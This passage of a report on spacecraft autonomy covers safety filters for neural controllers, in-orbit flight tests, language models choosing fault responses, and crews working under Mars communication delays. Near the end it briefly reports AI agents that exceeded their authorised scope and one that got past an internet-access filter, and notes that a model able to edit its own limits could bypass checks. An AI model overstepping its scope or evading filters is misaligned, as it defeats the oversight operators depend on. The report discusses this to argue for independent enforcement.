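These failures need different remedies. NEAR's engineers could have corrected the abort limit with data from the 1997 firing. A simulated abort, unlike more accurate sensors, would have revealed the command missing from NEAR's fallback. Changing the altitude limit for releasing the parachute would not have saved Schiaparelli, because its estimated altitude was negative and therefore below any reasonable limit.

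A monitor protects better against navigation errors when it does not rely on the navigation system's own estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the navigation is badly wrong on one approach in 100 and a separate sensor misses a dangerous approach one time in 100. If the two faults are unrelated, they occur together only once in 10,000 approaches. But the same error can mislead a monitor that uses the navigation's estimate, so the risk from that error remains one in 100. Engineers can also use independent monitors to keep learned controllers within limits.

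Many of the errors were in settings and command lists rather than in program logic. They included NEAR's acceleration limit and missing command, the setting that gave too much weight to DART's own estimate, and the duration of Schiaparelli's warning flag. Hoffman and colleagues argued that such settings need the same review and testing as program code. This matters for Perseverance too, because its planners change some limits for each drive.

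Adding checks does not always make a spacecraft safer, since a check on acceleration cancelled NEAR's burn. Designers therefore have to test each check against normal jolts and noisy readings, and decide what the craft will do if the check fails.

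## Learned controllers held inside limits by a safety filter

A learned controller is a neural network that engineers train instead of programming by hand. The usual method for steering is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator, earns points for good results and adjusts itself over thousands to millions of runs. The trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can test every input. Engineers can prove some things about networks mathematically, but Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, consider such proofs impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small problems and short periods.

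Runtime assurance lets a network steer without such a proof. A separate monitor checks each command before it reaches the thrusters or wheels, and passes it only if a simple backup controller could still keep the craft safe afterwards. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, which is easier than verifying the network, and they can replace the network without repeating that work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers still need some confidence in the network itself.

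The method also works when a person is steering. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Around the third shout, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

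### Safe states and a way out

A craft can obey every rule at one moment and still be certain to break one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall, so it is in the allowable set, which contains all states that break no rule. But it can't stop in time, so it is outside the safe set, which contains only states from which a controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

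The safe set depends on the backup controller as well as the hazard. A car with better brakes can safely drive faster towards the same wall. The backup doesn't have to complete the mission, so it can be much simpler than the network. A car's backup might only brake, and a spacecraft's might move the craft to an orbit where it can wait.

The simplest filter switches between the two controllers. It predicts where the network's command would take the craft by the next check and applies this rule:

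**If the predicted state is in the safe set, send the network's command. Otherwise, send the backup's command.**

In terms of the operating envelope, the safe set supplies the state limits and the backup supplies the fallback.

### A docking calculation

Suppose a craft is 50 metres from a space station and moving straight towards it. Its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second squared, and the mission's planners require it to be able to stop at least 5 metres short. The backup controller brakes at full power. At speed v and braking a, the stopping distance must fit into the remaining 45 metres:

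**v² / (2a) ≤ 45 m**

The speed may therefore reach √(2 × 0.01 × 45), or about 0.95 metres a second. That assumes the filter checks continuously and the craft's position estimate is exact.

If the filter checks only every 10 seconds, the craft could coast for that long before it starts to brake. The condition becomes

**10v + v² / (2a) ≤ 45 m**

and the speed limit falls to about 0.85. If the position could also be wrong by 3 metres, only 42 metres are left and the limit is about 0.82.

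A network might accelerate the craft between checks instead of letting it coast, so the filter has to examine the command as well as the speed. Suppose the craft knows its position exactly and is moving at 0.80 metres a second when the network commands full acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared towards the station for 10 seconds. The craft would cover 8.5 metres, reach 0.90 metres a second and need another 40.5 metres to stop. The total is 49 metres, so the filter has to reject the command.

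A switching filter would brake at full power, and the craft would be moving at 0.70 metres a second after 10 seconds. A correcting filter instead chooses the safe command closest to the network's. Here it would reduce the acceleration to about 0.0057 metres per second squared. The craft would speed up to 0.86 metres a second and could still stop exactly 5 metres from the station.

In general, a correcting filter chooses the command u that solves

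**minimise (u − u_network)², subject to every safety condition**

To avoid leaving the correction to the last moment, designers often write each condition with a control barrier function, h. This is a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then requires

**dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0**

where α is zero at the edge and increases further inside. The craft can approach the edge quickly from far away but only slowly when it is near, and once there it can't go any further.

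A correcting filter can handle several limits at once and interferes less with the network. A switching filter is easier to compute, and engineers can test its backup as a complete manoeuvre.

### How waiting shrinks the safe set

A long delay is a reason to give the onboard system more authority, but a craft's knowledge of its own situation can get worse while it waits. If the docking craft is holding its position 50 metres from the station when its distance sensor fails, its position error could grow by 2 centimetres a second. The table applies the same calculation, with a check every 10 seconds, and leaves out the small error in speed.

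| Time since the last measurement | Possible position error | Highest safe approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 0 m | 0.85 m/s |
| 10 min | 12 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 20 min | 24 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 30 min | 36 m | 0.34 m/s |
| 37.5 min | 45 m | 0 m/s |

If the craft asked Earth for help and waited 40 minutes for the answer, the filter would no longer allow any approach by the time the answer came. The craft might even have drifted inside the 5-metre margin, so a backup would have to move it away while there was still room, rather than only brake.

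Light time shrinks the safe set when the craft has to wait for a correction from Earth, as Perseverance did before it could find its own position on a map. With a working distance sensor, the craft could renew its measurement every few seconds and keep the same speed limit at any distance from Earth.

Human checks also go out of date. If engineers haven't reviewed the thrusters for weeks, they might cautiously assume 20% less braking power, which would lower the first speed in the table from 0.85 to 0.77 metres a second. Latency-adjusted autonomy should therefore let the onboard system handle more functions as the delay grows, without loosening the physical limits on each one. Those limits should depend on the accuracy of the craft's state estimate.

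### Simulated docking and inspection

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested four filters on a simulated 12-kilogram craft approaching another from 9.85 kilometres away. The craft had a speed limit of 10 metres a second along each axis, and a second limit that fell as it got closer, from about 0.4 metres a second at 50 metres to 0.2 at contact. Under a conventional controller that didn't account for either limit, the craft exceeded the limits without a filter and stayed within them with any of the four. The filters don't depend on how the controller works, so the result is relevant to neural networks, although the simulations didn't include one.

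Two of the filters used a formula for the safe set. The other two simulated the backup's path from the current state and checked whether it broke a rule, a method that engineers can use when they can't write the safe set as a formula. The simulation takes more computing time:

| How the filter judges safety | How it intervenes | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switches to the backup | 1.00 |
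| Formula | Corrects the command | 3.25 |
| Simulated backup path | Switches to the backup | 11.31 |
| Simulated backup path | Corrects the command | 13.33 |

The switching filter with a simulated path also "chattered", switching rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching filters for slow processors, and correcting filters for physical tests and operations if the computer can run them.

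The backup in the simulated-path filters was well suited to long delays because it steered the craft onto an elliptical path around the target, where it could wait for instructions without using fuel. But the filters simulated only five seconds of the backup's path. With a thrust of 1 newton, the craft would need about two minutes to brake from 10 metres a second, so a five-second forecast can't show that it will stop in time. A longer forecast would extend the guarantee but take more computing time.

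Later work used neural networks. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained to fly a spacecraft around another and inspect points on its surface, controlling the first craft's position and orientation. During training, a correcting filter enforced nine constraints on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power. The simulation could also run the filter more often than the network, which would shorten the gap between checks in the docking example.

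There may be no command that satisfies all nine constraints. For instance, turning the solar panels towards the Sun to recharge could point a sensor in a forbidden direction. The designers added slack variables, which let the filter violate selected constraints by as little as possible. The filter can then always find a command, but it no longer guarantees that those constraints will be met. People have to choose them in advance, and the choice matters more when nobody can be consulted during a conflict.

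Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) moved the method from simulation to hardware in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. They tested neural inspection controllers on drones that imitated spacecraft motion, while a filter enforced limits on position and speed.

### Astrobee

On 27 May 2025, a neural network steered Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The network received the robot's speed, rotation and distance from its goal, and set the force and torque. It had learned entirely in simulation,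 where the robot's goal and mass varied between runs.

In about seven minutes, the team completed eight manoeuvres, including an undocking, two 20-degree turns and two attempts to dock. The first docking attempt failed when Astrobee's position error exceeded a preset threshold. The software switched from the network to the robot's usual controller, which held Astrobee still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the signal dropped out.

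This switching monitor was simpler than the filter in the docking example. It reacted to an error that had already grown too large and didn't predict whether the usual controller could still keep the robot safe. Chapin and colleagues leave verifiable safety guarantees to future work. They couldn't determine the cause of the failure but suspect the system that estimates the robot's position. If so, the monitor and the backup relied on the same faulty source as the network, much as DART's collision avoidance did. The monitor detected this error, but it might miss one that made an off-course robot appear to be on course.

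The usual controller also flew more accurately than the network throughout the tests. The flight showed that a network trained in simulation could control the robot, but not that it was a better choice for these simple manoeuvres.

### InnoCube

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built mainly by the University of Würzburg, turns by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels. On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned it to a commanded orientation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The satellite took 114 seconds to settle within 1 degree of the target on every axis, and it stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded manoeuvre.

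A rule-based monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside the network. Engineers limited the wheels to 1,500 revolutions a minute on two axes and 700 on the third, although the network had trained with a maximum of about 16,400. The satellite could turn at no more than 20 degrees a second, because faster rotation could strain its flexible antennas, and an experiment could last no more than 15 minutes. If a reading passed a limit, the Safety Cage would switch off the network and leave the satellite idle until operators reset it.

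Limiting the wheel speed also limits how fast the satellite can spin if the network fails. Based on the wheel and satellite data from Djebko and colleagues, a wheel at its speed limit stores enough angular momentum to turn the satellite at about 12 degrees a second on two axes and about 24 on the long axis. The latter exceeds the limit of 20 degrees a second, so the separate check on rotation was still necessary.

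Going idle was a good fallback for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even when it tumbles. But a craft that went idle while approaching a station would keep moving towards it, so this fallback would be a poor choice there.

The network worked despite problems that its training had not included. When the wheels started up, they sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and their measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute. In seven manoeuvres on 17 December, the satellite got within 1 degree of its target each time, but it took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulations of the same manoeuvres.

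InnoCube's conventional controller reached that accuracy in only three of seven similar manoeuvres. Engineers had designed it for much looser requirements and hadn't tuned it after launch, so the comparison doesn't show that networks are better. The satellite measured its orientation with gyroscopes alone, so an unnoticed gyroscope error would affect the reported accuracy.

The Safety Cage never had to intervene. Djebko and colleagues call for formal verification methods to complement it, because neither the cage nor the network had been proven to keep the satellite safe.

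### Testing in stages

Hobbs and colleagues argue in their 2026 framework that spacecraft autonomy is caught in a "trust gap". Operators don't trust a system enough to fly it because it has had too few tests, and it gets few tests because they don't trust it. The framework addresses this by adding real equipment gradually:

| Stage | What is real | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first simple and then detailed | Nothing but the control software | Poor decisions and rare failures |
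| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Timing and software problems |
| Hardware in the loop | Control electronics, sensors and wheels | Delays and imperfect responses |
| Robotic emulation | Moving robots or drones | Effects of real noise and camera errors |
| Flight | The whole spacecraft | Differences between space and the tests |

At every stage of testing, the controller's commands have to affect the inputs it receives next. Traditional tests often feed recorded data to the software and check that it runs correctly. They can miss a controller that makes a small error, responds badly to the result and gets further off course with each command.

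The framework's example is a shoebox-sized satellite whose network chose where to point a sensor. The network had to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It sent target orientations to the ordinary control system, which drove the wheels. Before the flight, engineers ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight computer and eight with the control electronics. They skipped robotic emulation because the network didn't use a camera.

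The flight-computer tests revealed an error in how the software calculated target orientations. They also showed that the network was sending new commands before the satellite had settled after the last one, so the team made it send them less often. Both problems would have been harder to fix in orbit.

In flight, the satellite followed its target until the Sun came too close, then turned away. Its orientation matched the ground tests to within 5 degrees for most of the flight, with larger differences after big turns. Engineers made this comparison afterwards, using the satellite's actual starting position. This shows their model was accurate, but they couldn't have predicted the flight that precisely beforehand.

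The team also tried a watchdog on the flight data, a statistical model that uses activity inside the network to predict whether the network will keep meeting its requirements. The network's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That warning would be useful to an onboard system, but too short for a response from Earth, because a radio round trip takes slightly longer even when Mars is closest.

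A watchdog only gives a warning, so the framework pairs it with a safety filter that can change the command. Hobbs and colleagues leave the filter's results to future work. The flight is therefore good evidence for the staged tests and the network's pointing, but not for the filter.

| Flight test | What the network controlled | Protection | Did it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee | Force and torque | Switch to the usual controller if the position error was too large | Yes, once |
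| InnoCube | Reaction wheels | Limits on commands, and a switch to idle | Limits applied, but no switch to idle |
| Shoebox-sized satellite | Target orientations | Safety filter in the framework | Results not reported |

No published results from these flights yet show that a filter like the one in the docking example works in space. The existing evidence for such filters comes from simulations and drones. Two of the three flights involved only turning the spacecraft, which is less dangerous than moving it near another object.

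### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is a conditional proof that the craft will stay within the written limits whatever the network commands, but it doesn't cover whether the network completes its task. If the network keeps flying towards a limit, the filter could keep correcting it until fuel runs low, leaving the craft safe but useless. Engineers can add a fuel limit, but they must then ensure that the backup always has enough left.

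The proof also depends on a correct model of the craft. Suppose the docking craft's thrusters had the same 20-second delay as InnoCube's wheels, and the filter's designers didn't know about it. The filter would allow an approach at 0.85 metres a second. Including the distance travelled during a 10-second gap between checks and the 20-second delay, the craft would need about 62 metres to stop, but the station is only 50 metres away. If the designers knew about the delay, they could account for it by lowering the limit to about 0.69 metres a second. They can also design for a range of possible delays and thrust levels, though this makes the safe set smaller.

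The filter also needs a reliable estimate of the craft's state. An error of 3 metres is harmless if designers have allowed for it, but a filter working from a position that is 100 metres off can approve a command that causes a collision, unless an independent sensor reveals the error.

Finally, people have to be able to write the hazard as a formula. They can do this for a distance, a speed or an angle to the Sun, but not for something the craft can't measure, such as the firmness of Bennu's surface before contact. Models that choose among fault responses have the same problem, because whether a response is safe may depend on which part has failed. A filter can still block a response that would break a known limit, such as a minimum battery charge, but it can't check the diagnosis behind the response.

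## Language models as decision-makers for spacecraft faults

A safety filter can reject a dangerous command, but another system must choose which command to send. Fault protection can choose only among responses that engineers wrote beforehand, and it enters safe mode if none applies. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) calls rule-based autonomy certifiable but brittle. Several teams have therefore tested whether large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can choose a response to a fault that nobody foresaw.

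### Ten faults, three models

In the paper that introduced the Autonomy Necessity Score, de Curtò and colleagues also tested three language models, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-A22B, on ten spacecraft and underwater-vehicle faults. Each model received a numerical description of the fault, the communication delay, the timescale of critical events and a list of possible actions. It had to choose one action and give its confidence and reasons.

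The team gave each of the ten faults to each of the three models six times, three times at each of two settings for how much the answers could vary, for a total of 180 calls. The team scored the majority answer from the three runs at the lower setting. Llama was right on 8 of the 10 faults, Qwen on 6 and DeepSeek on 5. With so few faults, Llama's score is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

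De Curtò and colleagues describe two of the failures. In one, the clocks on a swarm of tiny satellites near Jupiter were drifting. Llama and Qwen chose to correct them immediately, but the correction would have taken eight minutes and used more observing time than it was worth. In the other, a buoy on Saturn's moon Titan had 10% less power than it needed, and DeepSeek chose to continue all the buoy's science anyway.

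The team also scored a simple rule that always chose the most cautious action, and it got every fault wrong. The most cautious action was therefore never the right answer in this set, but on a real spacecraft it often is, which is why safe mode exists. This means the test can't show whether a model would stop when it should, and it favours models that tend to avoid the most cautious option. The right action was also always on the list, so the models only had to choose an action that someone had already thought of.

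The models' stated confidence did not show whether they were right, averaging 0.84 for correct answers and 0.82 for wrong ones. The paper reports these same averages for all three models. A rule that let the spacecraft act whenever confidence exceeded 0.9 would have allowed the needless clock correction, because both models that chose it reported 0.92.

De Curtò and colleagues recommend a majority vote instead. But at the lower setting, a vote among repeated runs of one model would seldom change the answer, because the runs agreed with the model's majority answer 98.9% of the time. A vote among the three models would have got the clock fault wrong, because two of them made the same mistake.

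The average response took 1.96 seconds, which the paper presents as fast enough for a radiation-hardened computer. But the models ran on a cloud service, so this is little evidence of how fast they would run on spacecraft hardware. Speed matters less than accuracy, since a model that took two minutes would still answer long before Earth could. All three models were well behind the best of 2026. A newer one might score higher, but it would have to fit on the onboard computer for a spacecraft to use it without Earth.

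### A test in which caution was sometimes right

Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, tested a stronger model on a simulated autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). An AUV under ice can't contact anyone for help either. Conventional software steers the vehicle. When it detects abnormal behaviour, it sends the readings to a language model, which lists possible causes and writes a new mission plan. A separate program checks the plan before the vehicle follows it.

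The fault was a weight that slid forward inside the vehicle and pulled its nose down, as a battery had done on a real AUV. The tail fin could compensate for a 5-millimetre shift in the vehicle's centre of gravity, so the vehicle should continue. The fin could not compensate for a 50-millimetre shift, so the vehicle should drop a weight and abort. The team introduced the fault during either a descent or level cruising, and gave the models one of three levels of engineering guidance. Four models each faced every combination ten times, for a total of 480 trials.

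| Model | True cause among its top three | Right decision, small shift (cruise / descent) | Right decision, large shift (cruise / descent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 10–28% | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 60–78% | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% |
| gemma4:12b | 30–42% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

GPT-5.5 was best at finding the cause, but it failed to abort in two-thirds of the trials where the large shift happened during a descent. A diving vehicle is already pointing down and getting deeper, which partly hides the fault.

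Gemma aborted every time, so it was right in half the trials. Nemotron was much better at diagnosis but made the right decision in only about 48% of trials, slightly worse than always aborting. More engineering guidance in the prompt made no clear difference. Halba and colleagues conclude that engineers should test diagnosis and decisions separately.

This is better evidence than the ten-fault test because it includes many repeats, as well as both cases where continuing was right and cases where aborting was right. But it covers only one kind of fault, on a vehicle that can abort by floating upwards, which a spacecraft can't do.

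The three smaller models ran on a desktop graphics card, with median response times from about 45 seconds to just over four minutes. That is too slow for most emergencies during a seven-minute landing, but fast enough for a fault that takes an hour to become critical. If the spacecraft can safely wait longer, people on Earth can respond with help from much stronger models. An onboard model would be most useful for faults that can wait a few minutes but not long enough for help from Earth, and during solar conjunction.

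*SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for repairing software on satellites in Earth orbit. Language-model agents on the ground, which can use tools and respond to the results, diagnosed faults and wrote repairs. A separate program on each satellite installed the repairs and checked that they worked. In simulations with 16 to 64 satellites, the system restored 192 of 224 faulty applications within ten minutes, compared with 124 for the best alternative. At Mars, a single exchange could take 40 minutes, but a spacecraft in safe mode could wait for the repair.

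### AI Space Cortex

In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) tested a system for a future lander on an icy moon such as Europa. Their testbed at JPL had a robotic arm with seven joints, a camera on a mast and a square metre of artificial terrain. The system used the language model GPT-4o for some tasks and other methods for the rest.

| Task | Method |
|---|---|
| Check whether conditions allow sampling to start | Language model |
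| Rank possible sampling sites | Language model that can interpret images |
| Explain the choices to operators | Language model |
| Separate the objects in the camera image | Vision model |
| Test whether the ground is soft enough | Probe that measures force |
| Find a fault in the arm | MONSID, which compares readings with an engineering model |
| Recalibrate the arm | Statistical optimisation |

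In the first test, the team deliberately turned the scoop's wrist joint by about 30 degrees while the joint's sensor kept reporting the old position. The fault was not visible while the arm was at rest, so a person commanded another movement. MONSID then detected that the arm's position did not match its readings, and the arm's controller stopped the arm.

The system then moved the arm through 38 positions and used the camera to measure the error. It estimated an offset of about 33 degrees, which was accurate enough for the arm to collect and deliver its sample. Recalibration took 31 minutes and the whole test took 39 minutes, about as long as a radio round trip when Mars is far from Earth.

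The repair succeeded, but the language model did not find the fault or work out the correction, and engineers had built the recalibration routine beforehand. The test therefore shows that an onboard system can carry out a complicated repair, but not that a language model can handle an unforeseen fault.

The second test relied more on the language model, which rated possible sampling sites and gave the best one a confidence of 8 out of 10. The probe sank 6.7 centimetres there and less than 2 millimetres at any other site, so the arm took its sample from the model's first choice. The whole sequence took 8 minutes 40 seconds. Touma and colleagues report consistent choices across repeated trials but no success rate for the language model.

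### Language models in orbit

In April 2026, a satellite called YAM-9 used Gemma 3, a small model from Google DeepMind, to find features in its own images. Human Progress' *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* quotes an account describing this as the first reported use in orbit of a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. ScienceAlert's *In a first for science, this AI satellite can identify what it sees from space* reports that operators could describe what they wanted in ordinary language. The model was not used to deal with spacecraft faults.

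Satlyt, a satellite software company, has used a language model for something closer to fault response. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes a version of Gemma 3 with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that runs on a satellite, reads error logs and produces a short diagnosis with a recommended action. In two examples with deliberate software errors, it reduced about 1,300 bytes of data to under 470. At 40 bits a second, the rate OSIRIS-REx had during its descent, the shorter version would take about a minute and a half to send instead of nearly four and a half.

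Google DeepMind doesn't state whether these two tests ran in orbit or how often the model's diagnoses are correct. Satlyt is also testing a newer model on the ground. It uses about 4 of the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory and adds 7 to 8 watts to the computer's power consumption. With the same compression, Llama-3.3-70B would need about 35 gigabytes for its parameters alone.

A related test on the International Space Station used a model that analyses images of Earth rather than a language model. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that the model ran under ground command. On the ground, Boeing has run a language model on space-grade hardware and hopes that onboard AI will eventually carry out limited, verified responses. In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) designed an agent that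 works with a simulated satellite. The agent can prepare commands, but according to Luo and colleagues, an operator has to confirm them.

None of these accounts describes a language model with authority to command a real spacecraft's response to a fault. Satlyt wants its models to do more on board while operators keep command authority. Humans also reviewed Claude's routes for Perseverance before the rover received them.

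### Instructions and enforced limits

People can limit a language model by telling it what not to do or by using separate software to block forbidden actions. AI Space Cortex uses both methods. Operators can tell the language model to protect the scoop, or to choose sites more aggressively for the next 72 hours. A conventional program also removes any site the arm can't reach. The model may misjudge which sites are risky for the scoop, but it can't choose a site the program has removed.

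A language model generates its answer from all the text it receives, including its instructions, the sensor readings and the description of its task. An instruction can make a forbidden answer very unlikely but not impossible. Suppose a model stays within a limit in 99.9% of decisions and its violations are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

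Separate software can enforce the limit every time if its code and sensor readings are correct. The model must also be unable to bypass this software. If it could edit the file that contains the limits or send commands directly to the thrusters, the spacecraft would again depend on the model to stay within the limit.

Some capable AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its scope in internal tests, and the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got past a filter on its internet access. These incidents are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to keep an onboard model within its scope, though they don't show how often one would overstep, because these agents were not controlling spacecraft.

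### Let the model propose and other software decide

A safer design lets the model propose an action from a fixed list, while separate software checks the proposal and carries it out. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) calls structured action interfaces and independent authorisation essential as onboard agents gain more freedom to plan. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, recommends clear limits on authority and suggests referring ambiguous faults to the ground. At Mars, referring a fault to the ground works only if there is enough time to wait for an answer.

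Suppose an orbiter's battery is draining and none of the prepared responses has worked. Fault protection has already put the orbiter into safe mode. The model receives the sensor readings and may propose one of four actions:

| Action the model may propose | What the separate software checks |
|---|---|
| Switch off an instrument | The spacecraft can survive without it |
| Switch to the spare power converter | The spare is unused and the battery has enough charge for the switch |
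| Turn the solar panels towards the Sun | The turn will not point the camera at the Sun |
| Wait for Earth | The battery will last until an answer can arrive |

The model returns the name of an action and its reasons. The checking software ignores the reasons and tests the action against the sensor readings. If the action passes, the software sends the command, confirms that it had the intended effect and records the result. If it fails, or if the model doesn't answer in time, the software uses a fallback that engineers chose beforehand.

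This design would have caught only some of the errors in the tests. A simple power calculation could have stopped the Titan buoy from continuing all its science. The needless clock correction would probably have passed, because it wasted observing time without putting the satellites in danger. Even with checks that protect the spacecraft, people still need evidence that the model makes useful choices.

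GPT-5.5's failure to abort the dive is harder to catch because the danger came from continuing the dive, which software that checks only new commands could miss. The vehicle also needs a rule that aborts the dive if the tail fin stays at its limit for too long, whatever the model proposes. Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection was a similar safeguard for the Remote Agent.

When a new kind of fault occurs, a model can combine actions from the fixed list in ways nobody planned, but it can't use a remedy that isn't on the list. A longer list would cover more faults but be harder to test. With 20 actions, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three, and each could have different effects depending on the spacecraft's condition. The software therefore has to recheck the spacecraft's state before every step, even if each action was individually approved before launch.

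## Crews working under Mars delays

A crew can respond to an unfamiliar fault without waiting for Earth. They can look at the broken part, try a repair and reject the software's advice. But a Mars crew might have only four members, and today's astronauts depend on far more people than that. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) describes a front room of 15 to 20 specialists at mission control, within a network of more than 80 people.

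### What mission control does

The people on the ground monitor the spacecraft's readings, send it commands and guide astronauts through procedures, often correcting mistakes as they happen. When something breaks in an unexpected way, they also do almost all the creative problem-solving. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) reports that the engineers at one meeting about the International Space Station had a combined 747 years of relevant experience.

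Apollo 13 shows how much of this work happens on Earth. After an oxygen tank exploded in April 1970, the crew and controllers had less than three hours to shut down the command module and move the astronauts into the lunar lander. When carbon dioxide later built up there, engineers in Houston worked out how to connect the command module's square filters to the lander using materials on board. They tested the adapter, then read the instructions to the crew.

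If the spacecraft had been at Mars, the engineers could still have solved the filter problem, because they had more than a day. The first three hours would have been much harder, because a 40-minute round trip would have allowed at most four exchanges, even with instant replies.

Improving the written procedures would help a crew only up to a point. Vera describes today's procedures as "one failure deep", so they may not work if a second part fails. Flight controllers also consider how soon a fault will have an effect, which further failure would be worst, whether several alarms share a cause, and which other readings would confirm it. A failed cooling loop could overheat both a pump and a computer, and a crew that followed the separate procedure for each could miss the failed loop.

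According to Vera, vehicle incidents needing urgent diagnosis have occurred on the space station an average of 1.7 times a year. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five, and the chance of at least one during a 13-day conjunction would be roughly 6%. Apollo averaged three significant incidents per mission, on flights of less than two weeks. Neither vehicle closely resembles a Mars ship, so these rates are only a rough guide.

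### Tests of problem-solving under delay

In May and June 2012, NASA tested how astronauts and experienced flight controllers would cope with communication delays. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes crews of four working through a two-hour schedule in a mock spacecraft in Houston, supported by flight controllers in eight positions. The one-way delay was 1.2 seconds, 5 seconds, 50 seconds or 5 minutes. Some runs included equipment failures or a medical emergency.

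The teams first worked with tools like those used for the space station, then with new ones that included text messages, procedures that showed everyone which step the crew had reached, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. When the delay increased from 50 seconds to 5 minutes, the crew's workload rose with the old tools but fell or stayed the same with the new ones. The controllers' workload rose with both sets of tools, according to Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*.

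This is good evidence that a crew can work more independently with the right tools. But the teams always used the old tools first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Ute Fischer and Kathleen Mosier studied problem-solving under delay in laboratory experiments where people in separate rooms worked together to repair simulated spacecraft systems. In a 2014 experiment, teams took significantly longer with a delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. However, teams without a delay may have been more likely to make incorrect repairs.

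*Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay* (Mosier and Fischer, 2023) tested rules designed to help people keep track of which message answered which. The study used 24 teams of three dealing with life-support failures. The rules helped teams maintain a shared understanding and keep related information together, but did not reduce misunderstandings. In simulated missions, crews trained in the rules rated their communication with mission control about as highly on days with a delay as on days without one.

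Students took part in the laboratory work, according to San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges*. Astronauts have more experience, which could matter because *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams*, which includes a long spaceflight simulation, reports that experience with the task reduced the harm delay did to team performance.

#### The missing 22-minute test

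Parisi and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on communication delay. Only four, all by Fischer, Mosier and their collaborators, studied problem-solving at a Mars-like delay. All four used a one-way delay of five minutes, well below the maximum of about 22 minutes.

In two hours, a crew could exchange messages with Earth 12 times at a one-way delay of five minutes, but only twice at 22 minutes. At five minutes, people on Earth can help diagnose a problem by asking for readings and suggesting tests. At 22 minutes, the crew would have to do most of the diagnosis alone.

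A 2025 update by Karasinski and colleagues covered 52 experiments from 48 papers. Only 15 were relevant to spaceflight and examined how changing the delay affected people. The update still lists the lack of direct comparisons between different delays as a major gap. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) used a 20-minute one-way delay, which is closer to the maximum, during a 21-day simulated mission, but it examined the controllers rather than the crew.

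### What simulated missions add

Longer simulations show how delays affect daily life and teamwork. The table gives results from Karasinski and colleagues' review.

| Setting | Delay tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mars-500, a 105-day isolation study | 20 minutes | Crews liked having more freedom to plan their work |
| NEEMO, NASA's undersea missions | 5 and 10 minutes | Scientists needed better tools to advise a crew within 5 minutes |
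| BASALT, field tests of Mars exploration | 5 and 10 minutes | Little or no difference between the two delays |
| HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston | 3 minutes | One message in five reached its destination, compared with four in five without a delay |
| International Space Station | 50 seconds | Crew well-being and the quality of communication fell |

The Mars-500 crew gained more freedom at the same time as the delay began, so researchers could not separate the effects of the two. According to Parisi and colleagues, a later Mars-500 mission varied the delay from 8 to only 736 seconds, or about 12 minutes. The undersea missions also had small samples, and *NEEMO 18-20* involved just 12 people across three missions.

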